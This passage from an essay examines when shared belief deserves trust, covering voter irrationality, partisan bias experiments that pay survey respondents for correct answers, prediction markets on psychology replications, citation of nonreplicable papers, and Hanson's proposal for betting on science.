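Some survey answers can be checked without relying on experts. In another survey Caplan cites, 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest areas of federal spending, and 14% named Social Security. Foreign aid was about 1% of the budget. Errors like this don't cancel out, because few people underestimate a figure that is already so close to zero.

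### In defence of majorities

The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who defends majority rule in *Democratic Reason* (2013), objects to judging voters by how closely they agree with a group of experts, such as economists. Economists may be right about immigration, but they learned their subject from much the same textbooks, so they can share errors too. Adjusting for income and party doesn't remove the effects of that training.

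Landemore's own argument relies on people thinking in different ways. She draws on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that under certain conditions a varied group can solve a problem better than a group of the best individual problem-solvers, because the best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place. One of her illustrations is the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a jury that is about to convict a young man slowly changes its mind. One juror, for example, isn't the cleverest in the room, but he grew up in a slum and is the only one who knows how people hold a switchblade, so he sees that the stabbing doesn't fit the prosecution's story.

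Jurors can hear each other's reasons, but a hundred million voters mostly can't. Landemore therefore gives an important role to elected assemblies, where representatives can deliberate before they vote. For the votes themselves, she relies partly on Condorcet's theorem, which requires people to be right more often than chance. Caplan presents evidence that people don't meet this condition on some economic questions.

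Donald Wittman, an economist who defended democracy in the 1990s, relied more on competition between politicians. A candidate whose opponent misleads the public can win votes by exposing the falsehood. This gives someone a reason to correct public opinion, as the market argument requires. But the correction wins votes if people believe it, whether or not it is true, and a flattering falsehood might win more.

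Landemore and Caplan are also partly answering different questions. Landemore wants to show that the many are likely to govern more wisely than the few, and a majority could do that while being badly wrong about immigration. Her argument gives people much more reason to accept election results than to adopt the majority's view of economics.

### The marketplace of rationalizations

Voters can't believe something just because they want to. No reward, for example, could make a person sincerely believe that two and two make five. According to the philosopher Daniel Williams in *The marketplace of rationalizations* (2022), people can adopt the beliefs they want only if they find reasons that seem to support them. Convincing reasons are hard to come up with, and when many people want the same belief, others can make a living by supplying reasons for it.

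Williams calls these reasons rationalizations. People reward those who produce them with subscriptions, attention that the producer can sell to advertisers, and admiration. Admiration is the main reward for many of the people who argue about politics online without earning anything. Demand changes with events. If a party is caught in a scandal, its supporters need an explanation, so a commentator who finds a good one can gain many followers. Others notice and start to offer their own.

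This resembles Hayek's market for tin, in which manufacturers can respond to a shortage without knowing its cause. Commentators can likewise respond to demand without realising what their audience wants from them, and many may sincerely think they are just reporting the facts. The market combines much scattered information and directs talented people to where demand is strongest. But the information is about what people want to believe, so the market could work efficiently without bringing anyone closer to the truth.

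The product is more often a selection of true facts than a lie, because people can't use a claim to justify a belief if they recognise that the claim is false. Suppose each of two parties has ten scandals in a year, and a newspaper covers nine of one party's and two of the other's. Every article may be accurate, but readers will get a very wrong idea of which party is more corrupt. Williams cites research that found that American newspapers with mostly Democratic readers gave more coverage to Republican scandals, while those with mostly Republican readers gave more to Democratic ones.

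People may choose news they agree with because it is reasonable to trust a newspaper less when it keeps printing claims that seem false. Williams argues that this can't fully explain their choices, because partisans will give up money to avoid reading the other side's arguments. Their beliefs about policy also seem to matter less to them than their beliefs about the parties. Republican voters largely accepted Donald Trump's new positions on trade and foreign policy, while right-wing media kept supplying reasons to think that Democrats were dangerous. Williams calls his article speculative, and most of the studies he relies on were not designed to test his theory.

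The theory might explain why learning more about politics doesn't always make people more accurate. The federal deficit fell by more than half during Bill Clinton's first term, but in a survey from the time, moderately well-informed Republicans were more mistaken about this than Republicans who knew the least about politics. Informed traders tend to correct the price on an exchange, whereas the people who follow political news most closely may have collected the most reasons for believing something false.

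### Paying people for correct answers

If people hold false beliefs because being wrong has little penalty, increasing the penalty should reduce those beliefs. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues tested this with factual questions that Democrats and Republicans usually answer differently, such as what happened to the deficit under a particular president. In their first experiment, described in Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), some people only answered the questions, while others also entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card in which each correct answer raised their chances of winning. The raffle reduced the gap between the parties' answers by about 55%.

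In a second experiment, researchers paid people directly for correct answers, which reduced the gap by about 60%. When they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap was about 80% smaller than without any payment.

To see why the second payment matters, suppose a question has four possible answers, a correct one earns $1, and a person values giving the answer that favours their party at 10 cents. Someone who knows the correct answer will give it even if it embarrasses their party, because the dollar is worth more to them than the 10 cents. Someone who has no idea can expect 25 cents from any answer, so they will choose the one that favours their party, which is worth 35 cents to them in total. If "don't know" pays 40 cents, they will choose that instead. The further fall in the gap therefore suggests that some of the apparent disagreement comes from people who don't know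 the answer and guess in their party's favour.

Bullock and colleagues conclude that the gap between the parties' factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real". The journalism publication Nieman Lab (2013) likewise suggested that some of America's polarization might be superficial. In Bet On It's *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, Caplan instead counted the results as evidence that weak incentives make people irrational about politics. He was delighted by them, and their size surprised even him.

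These interpretations don't fit together very well. If people knew the right answer and gave the wrong one to support their party, they were insincere, but their beliefs were accurate. Caplan's theory is about people who believe what they say, so it fits the results better if the payment made people think harder. For example, someone might remember that several local shops had closed and infer that unemployment had probably risen, but only if they had something to gain from the effort.

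Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna published similar experiments in 2015 on how people describe the state of the economy. Payments for accuracy significantly reduced the differences between the parties' supporters, and so did an on-screen message asking people to be accurate. The message gave them no new information, so they must already have been able to give better answers. Prior and his colleagues concluded that people often choose an answer that suits their party even when they know, or could have worked out, that a less flattering one is correct. The first case is insincerity and the second is lazy thinking, and the experiments can't fully separate them. But a small payment probably didn't change many firm convictions in the time it takes to answer a survey.

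A smaller gap also doesn't mean people know more. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans answer a question correctly without payment, a gap of 30 points. With payments for "don't know", the figures might be 38% and 32%. The gap has shrunk by 80%, but the average share of correct answers has fallen from 45% to 35%, because people who had been guessing now admit they don't know. Bullock and colleagues found that Americans know little about politics but often acknowledge this when paid to do so. An ordinary poll doesn't record their uncertainty, so someone who uses it as a guide to the truth will count guesses as beliefs.

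Nobody pays voters for being right, either. They have about as little personally at stake when marking a ballot as when answering an unpaid survey, so people who give their party's answer in a poll may well vote on the same basis, even if they would answer differently for a dollar.

### Where false beliefs are expensive

Outside politics, people often do suffer from their own mistakes. Cardiff University's *Thoughts for Sale* compares the mind to a business, which has to sell its products as well as make them. Some beliefs help people get along with others, while true beliefs about nutrition help them choose a better diet. People have more reason to get a belief right the more it affects their own lives.

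On a single subject, a person can hold some beliefs that would cost them money if wrong and others that wouldn't. A farmer who wrongly thinks immigrants are bad workers will hire fewer of them and may have to pay more to get the harvest in. If the farmer also wrongly thinks immigration is ruining the national economy, that mistake costs the farmer nothing. Farmers' opinions of the workers therefore deserve more trust than their opinions of the economy.

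Newspaper readers have a similar range of interests. They want an accurate weather forecast because they will get wet if it is wrong, and they find out the next day, but they may want the political column to agree with them. Williams expects competition to favour producers who are careful and willing to admit mistakes when people need information to make decisions, as it does in the theory that Holmes's market seems to depend on.

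Experience corrects a false belief only if the harm from it comes quickly and has an obvious cause. A person who follows a bad diet for thirty years and then falls ill can't tell whether the diet caused the illness, and neither can the neighbours. Popular beliefs about nutrition may therefore be much less reliable than popular beliefs about which local roads flood, even though diet matters more.

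Experience corrects some errors better than others. If villagers think a poisonous mushroom is safe, someone will eat it and get sick, and the others will learn of the mistake. If they think a safe mushroom is poisonous, nobody will eat it, and the mistake can last for generations, though they lose only a few meals by it. The villagers' shared opinion should therefore be more reliable when they call a mushroom safe than when they call it poisonous. Houses stay overpriced longer than they stay underpriced for a similar reason, since the people who could correct the error have no easy way to act on it.

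## Scientific consensus compared with bets on replication

Scientists are rewarded for correcting each other, even though no exchange sets a price on their theories. A chemist can build a career on showing that a famous result is wrong, while a voter gets no reward for looking up the true size of the foreign-aid budget. If the argument for trusting shared belief works anywhere outside a market, it should work for scientific consensus.

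### Credit for being first

Scientists compete mainly for credit, in the form of citations, prizes and better jobs. The first person to publish a discovery gets most of the credit, even if someone else makes the same discovery only a month later. Scientists therefore hurry to publish, much as traders hurry to act on news. Unlike traders, they have to show their evidence to get credit, so others can read that evidence instead of inferring it from a price.

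The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, a 1990 article, that ambition can also spread scientists sensibly across rival approaches. Suppose ten chemists want to find the structure of a molecule. If all ten use the more promising method, it has a 60% chance of success, so each has a 6% chance of getting the credit. A chemist who tries the other method alone has a 10% chance. People keep switching until seven are using the first method, which then has a 56% chance of success, and three are using the second, which has a 24% chance. Each chemist now has an 8% chance of the credit. If a fourth person would raise the second method's chance only to 28%, or 7% each, nobody else switches. The chance that at least one method works is

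1 − 0.44 × 0.76 = 67%,

up from 60%. Ten chemists who cared only about using the best method would all have stayed with the first one. Kitcher didn't claim that selfish scientists always reach the best division, but they can do better than high-minded ones who all make the same choice.

In such a field, some scientists work on theories they consider unlikely, so counting how many work on each theory is a poor way to find out what they believe.

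### Where credit and truth part

Scientists usually give colleagues credit for a result before anyone has checked it. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) complained that a persuasive story does more for an academic's career than a correct result. He made an exception for the most experimental fields, where feedback is direct and frequent.

Researchers get little credit for replications, which repeat earlier studies to see whether their results hold up. *Are Psychology Journals Anti-replication?* cites a survey of 100 leading journals in which replications made up 1% of published studies.

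A preference for surprising results can fill journals with errors even if everyone is honest. Suppose psychologists test 1,000 surprising hypotheses, of which 90 are true. Their experiments detect 70% of the true effects and, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, give positive results for 5% of the false hypotheses. The psychologists get 63 correct positive results and about 46 mistaken ones. If journals publish only positive results, about 42% of what they publish is wrong.

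These numbers are close to real estimates for psychology. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues calculated from betting prices that a typical hypothesis in three leading journals had a 9% chance of being true before the first test and a 56% chance after a positive result. A successful replication raised that chance to 98%, and a failed one lowered it to about 6%.

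### Prices for published findings

Those prices came from markets on 44 psychology studies that other researchers were about to repeat. In nearly every case, a contract paid $1 if the replication found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The traders were psychologists, from graduate students to professors, who each received $100 to trade with over two weeks. They could not bet on their own replications. Before trading began, they estimated each study's chances of replicating in a survey.

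When Dreber and colleagues published their results, 41 of the replications were complete and 16 had succeeded. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 29 of the 41, or 71%. The average survey answer was right about 23 of 40, or 58%, and giving more weight to people who rated themselves as experts reduced this to 20. Someone who predicted failure every time would have been right about 25 of the 41, or 61%, which is four fewer than the markets and slightly better than the survey.

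Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from these two prestigious journals. They collected more data if a first attempt failed, because original studies tend to exaggerate effect sizes. Thirteen of the findings replicated, and predictions from the market and the survey were each correct for 18 of the 21.

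*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined these two projects with two others. It used survey answers only from people who also traded, so the surveys and markets drew on the same forecasters.

| Findings from | Number | Replicated | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three psychology journals | 40 | 15 | 28 | 23 |
| Two economics journals | 18 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
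| Various psychology journals | 24 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 13 | 18 | 18 |
| All four projects | 103 | 50 | 75 (73%) | 68 (66%) |

The difference between 73% and 66% could easily be chance. The market prices were also closer to the outcomes, with an average error of 38 percentage points compared with 42 for the survey. That difference is harder to attribute to chance. Even so, asking people for probabilities achieved most of the market's accuracy, as it did in the forecasting contests on world events.

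The prices were too high. They averaged 63 cents, but only 49% of the findings replicated, so selling one contract on every finding at the final price would have made about 14 cents per contract. Some of the failed replications may have missed a real effect, but traders knew how large the new samples would be and could have allowed for that. The markets predicted failure much more reliably than success. Only three of the 31 findings priced below 50 cents replicated, while 25 of the other 72 failed.

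### What the traders knew

Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objected that few traders would have run an experiment on the hypothesis they were betting on, so they could contribute only opinions. But much of the useful information was already in the original papers. A study's p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect, so a lower p-value usually means stronger evidence. In the pooled data, about 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. These rates imply that someone using only this p-value cutoff would have correctly predicted 75 of the 103 outcomes, as many as the markets did.

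In a later project on COVID-19 research, the markets opened at prices based on p-values. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports that the opening prices were right 76% of the time, the final prices 69% and a survey 72%. The fall from 76% to 69% amounts to only two of the 29 replications, but there is no sign that trading improved the forecasts.

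The traders probably knew something beyond the p-values, since their prices in the pooled data correlated more closely with the outcomes than the p-value categories did. That knowledge may have been fairly ordinary, though, because a review, *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, notes that even lay people seem to predict replications better than chance. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* found little evidence that 39 researchers could forecast the results of 22 new tests when they had no earlier study to examine. Forecasters seem to be better at recognising weak evidence than at knowing which hypotheses are true.

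Later projects support the claim that researchers can recognise which findings will replicate. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists bet on whether 41 online experiments would replicate, and used the market prices to choose which to repeat. Ten of the 12 experiments with the highest prices replicated, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest.

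The largest test so far is SCORE, an American government programme involving 865 researchers. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. About half succeeded, but the share ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success. PAA's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026) describes human experts as "reasonably accurate" at forecasting the results.

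The experts were less successful at comparing whole fields. Researchers in a 2020 forecasting study, *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, expected 58% of economics findings to replicate but only 42% of those in psychology and education. Dolan (2026) reports in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* that success rates were similar across fields.

A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) shows that one original study and one replication of typical size often contain too little information to decide. Traders who predict replications well are therefore predicting the outcome of an imperfect test of the original finding.

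### What researchers know and what they cite

These results suggest that the scientific literature leaves out information that scientists have:

1. Traders had not seen the replications, but their prices distinguished fairly well between findings that would hold up and findings that would not.
2. The warning signs were therefore available before anyone repeated the studies.
3. A literature that used this information would rely less on the doubtful findings.
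4. If it doesn't, someone who defers to the literature is deferring to something less accurate than what researchers would say if asked.

The second step is weaker when applied to the reviewers who accepted the papers. The psychology studies in the first set of markets came out in 2008, and people bet on them in 2012 and 2014, when psychologists had become much more suspicious of such results. But the p-values were available from the start, and anyone citing the papers in 2015 could have shared the traders' doubts.

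Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, tested the third step on 80 papers from the psychology, economics, and *Nature* and *Science* replication projects. By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had received about 153 more citations on average than papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. Papers with lower market prices also had more citations. The gap did not close after the failures became public, and only 12% of the later citations they checked mentioned the failure. They suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, although they say their data can't establish the cause.

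Gelman (2024), in a blog post also called *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, pointed out that the press release had misreported 153 more citations as "153 times more". He agreed with a correspondent, Carol Ting, that one replication that misses a statistical threshold doesn't make a paper "nonreplicable". A reader of the post noted that the pattern can arise without lax reviewers, because strange results are more likely both to be flukes and to attract attention. Reviewers would have to be stricter than usual with strange results to prevent it.

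*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) provides stronger evidence that researchers do react to failed replications. It compares the citations each of 228 psychology papers received after failing to replicate with the number its earlier record would predict. Citations averaged 20.8 a year, 14% below the predicted 24.1, and the gap grew with time. Other criticism of the same papers might have caused part of the decline.

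Both studies can be right, because a doubtful paper that drops from 50 citations a year to 43 has lost 14% but still gets more than a sound paper with 25. The correction is real but slow, and it may be even slower in economics. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, by Ankel-Peters and Fiala, found that critical comments in a leading economics journal had no effect on citations of the papers they criticised, even when the comments identified substantive problems. In systems biology, however, *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found that models other people can reproduce have recently attracted about 30% more citations than those they can't.

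It may be reasonable for journals to publish some weak findings. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* notes that nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations in their first three years. Checking every article before publication would waste effort on results few people use, so it may be better to publish first and replicate the findings that attract interest. This works if people wait for the replication before relying on a finding and take notice when it fails. The 12% figure suggests that many don't. Authors may cite a paper without believing it, and a reader who finds a hundred citations can't tell how many are endorsements. A finding that has survived several independent checks therefore deserves much more deference than one that has only been widely cited.

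### Two treatments and a network of scientists

Citations are one way for scientists to learn about each other's results. In 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model in which learning as much as possible as quickly as possible can backfire.

In the model, scientists choose between two treatments. Suppose they know the old one cures 50% of patients. The new one cures 51%, but they know only that its rate is either 51% or 49%. Each scientist uses whichever treatment currently seems better, then updates their beliefs based on their own results and those of the scientists they are connected to. Only patients who receive the new treatment provide information, since everyone already knows how well the old one works.

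Now suppose everyone is 60% confident that the new treatment is better, and an early trial cures only 44 of 100 patients. A result that bad or worse happens about one time in ten even if the new treatment is better. Each failure multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 49/51 and each cure by 51/49, so the trial lowers confidence from 60% to 48%. If everyone hears about it, they all go back to the old treatment and nobody tests the new one again, so if the new one is better, the mistake is permanent. If some scientists don't hear about it, they keep testing, and their results may eventually change the others' minds.

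In Zollman's simulations, groups in which each scientist heard from only two neighbours took longer to agree than groups in which everyone heard from everyone, but they settled on the better treatment more often. Scientists who settle on the worse treatment do so because they stop producing new evidence, even though they share all the evidence they have. In the cascade in which a thousand people follow two, by contrast, people share only their conclusions.

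Communication also gives each scientist more data, so a run of unlucky results is less misleading. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor repeated the simulations in 2017 with other parameters. They found that extra communication did noticeable harm only when the problem was hard, meaning that there were few scientists, the trials were small and the treatments were almost equally good. Otherwise, well-connected groups were faster than the others and about as reliable. They concluded that advising scientists to communicate less would generally be a mistake.

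Zollman's scientists also care only about curing the next patient. Kitcher's ambitious chemists might keep testing a treatment that everyone else had abandoned, because whoever showed that it worked would get all the credit.

### Hanson's plan for betting on science

Hanson thought credit came too late and went too often to the wrong people. His example was Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, about three decades before geologists began to take it seriously. Under Hanson's proposal, which he called "idea futures", Wegener could have opened a market on whether a panel of geologists would eventually accept the theory, and offered to bet at odds implying a 20% chance. Opponents who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or let the 20% stand as the public estimate.

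Research funders could subsidise markets on questions they wanted answered, without choosing who should study them. In Hanson's illustration, a laboratory spends $300,000 to find out whether the neutrino, a particle, has more than a certain mass. The market price implies a 4% chance that it does. The laboratory finds that the chance is at most 0.1%, quietly bets against it until the price falls to 2.5%, and then publishes. When the price reaches 0.7%, the laboratory starts to sell its contracts and makes $400,000. This answers the objection that traders bring only opinions, because the market pays for new experiments. But the laboratory gains only about 2.5 cents on each $1 contract, so it would need roughly 16 million contracts, which would tie up about $15 million.

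One of the more than thirty objections Hanson answered was that scientific questions take too long to settle. He replied that people buy forty-year bonds without expecting to hold them for forty years, and that traders could likewise sell when opinion moved their way. He conceded that the reward for being right decades early might be small. Selling early also means predicting what other traders will do, which is the problem Keynes described.

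Another objection was the expense of judging, which Hanson suggested covering with a lottery. Suppose a market holds $10, a judge costs $5, and traders will give up at most 10% of the money in fees. The $10 buys a one-in-five chance of $50. If the bet wins, 10% of the $50 pays the judge. If it loses, all the contracts become worthless and there is nothing to judge. Dreber and colleagues similarly suggest saving money on replications by opening markets on many studies and then repeating a random selection.

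Judges can also be wrong. Hanson would let them wait until the answer was obvious, and he assumed that people who study a question long enough would eventually agree. He didn't try to prove that their final opinion would be true, but he saw no better standard for rewarding academics. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* describes the difficulty of finding suitable questions as a major obstacle, because a single event rarely settles a hypothesis. Osipov and Osipov propose a play-money market designed to avoid judges.

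In *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* (1995), Hanson was confident that such markets could sometimes bring about useful research. He called it an open question whether the better incentives would be worth the extra work of wording questions, judging them and following prices. The replication markets haven't settled this, because traders bet on experiments that someone else had already agreed to repeat. That tested how well traders forecast results, but not whether betting would lead anyone to do the research.
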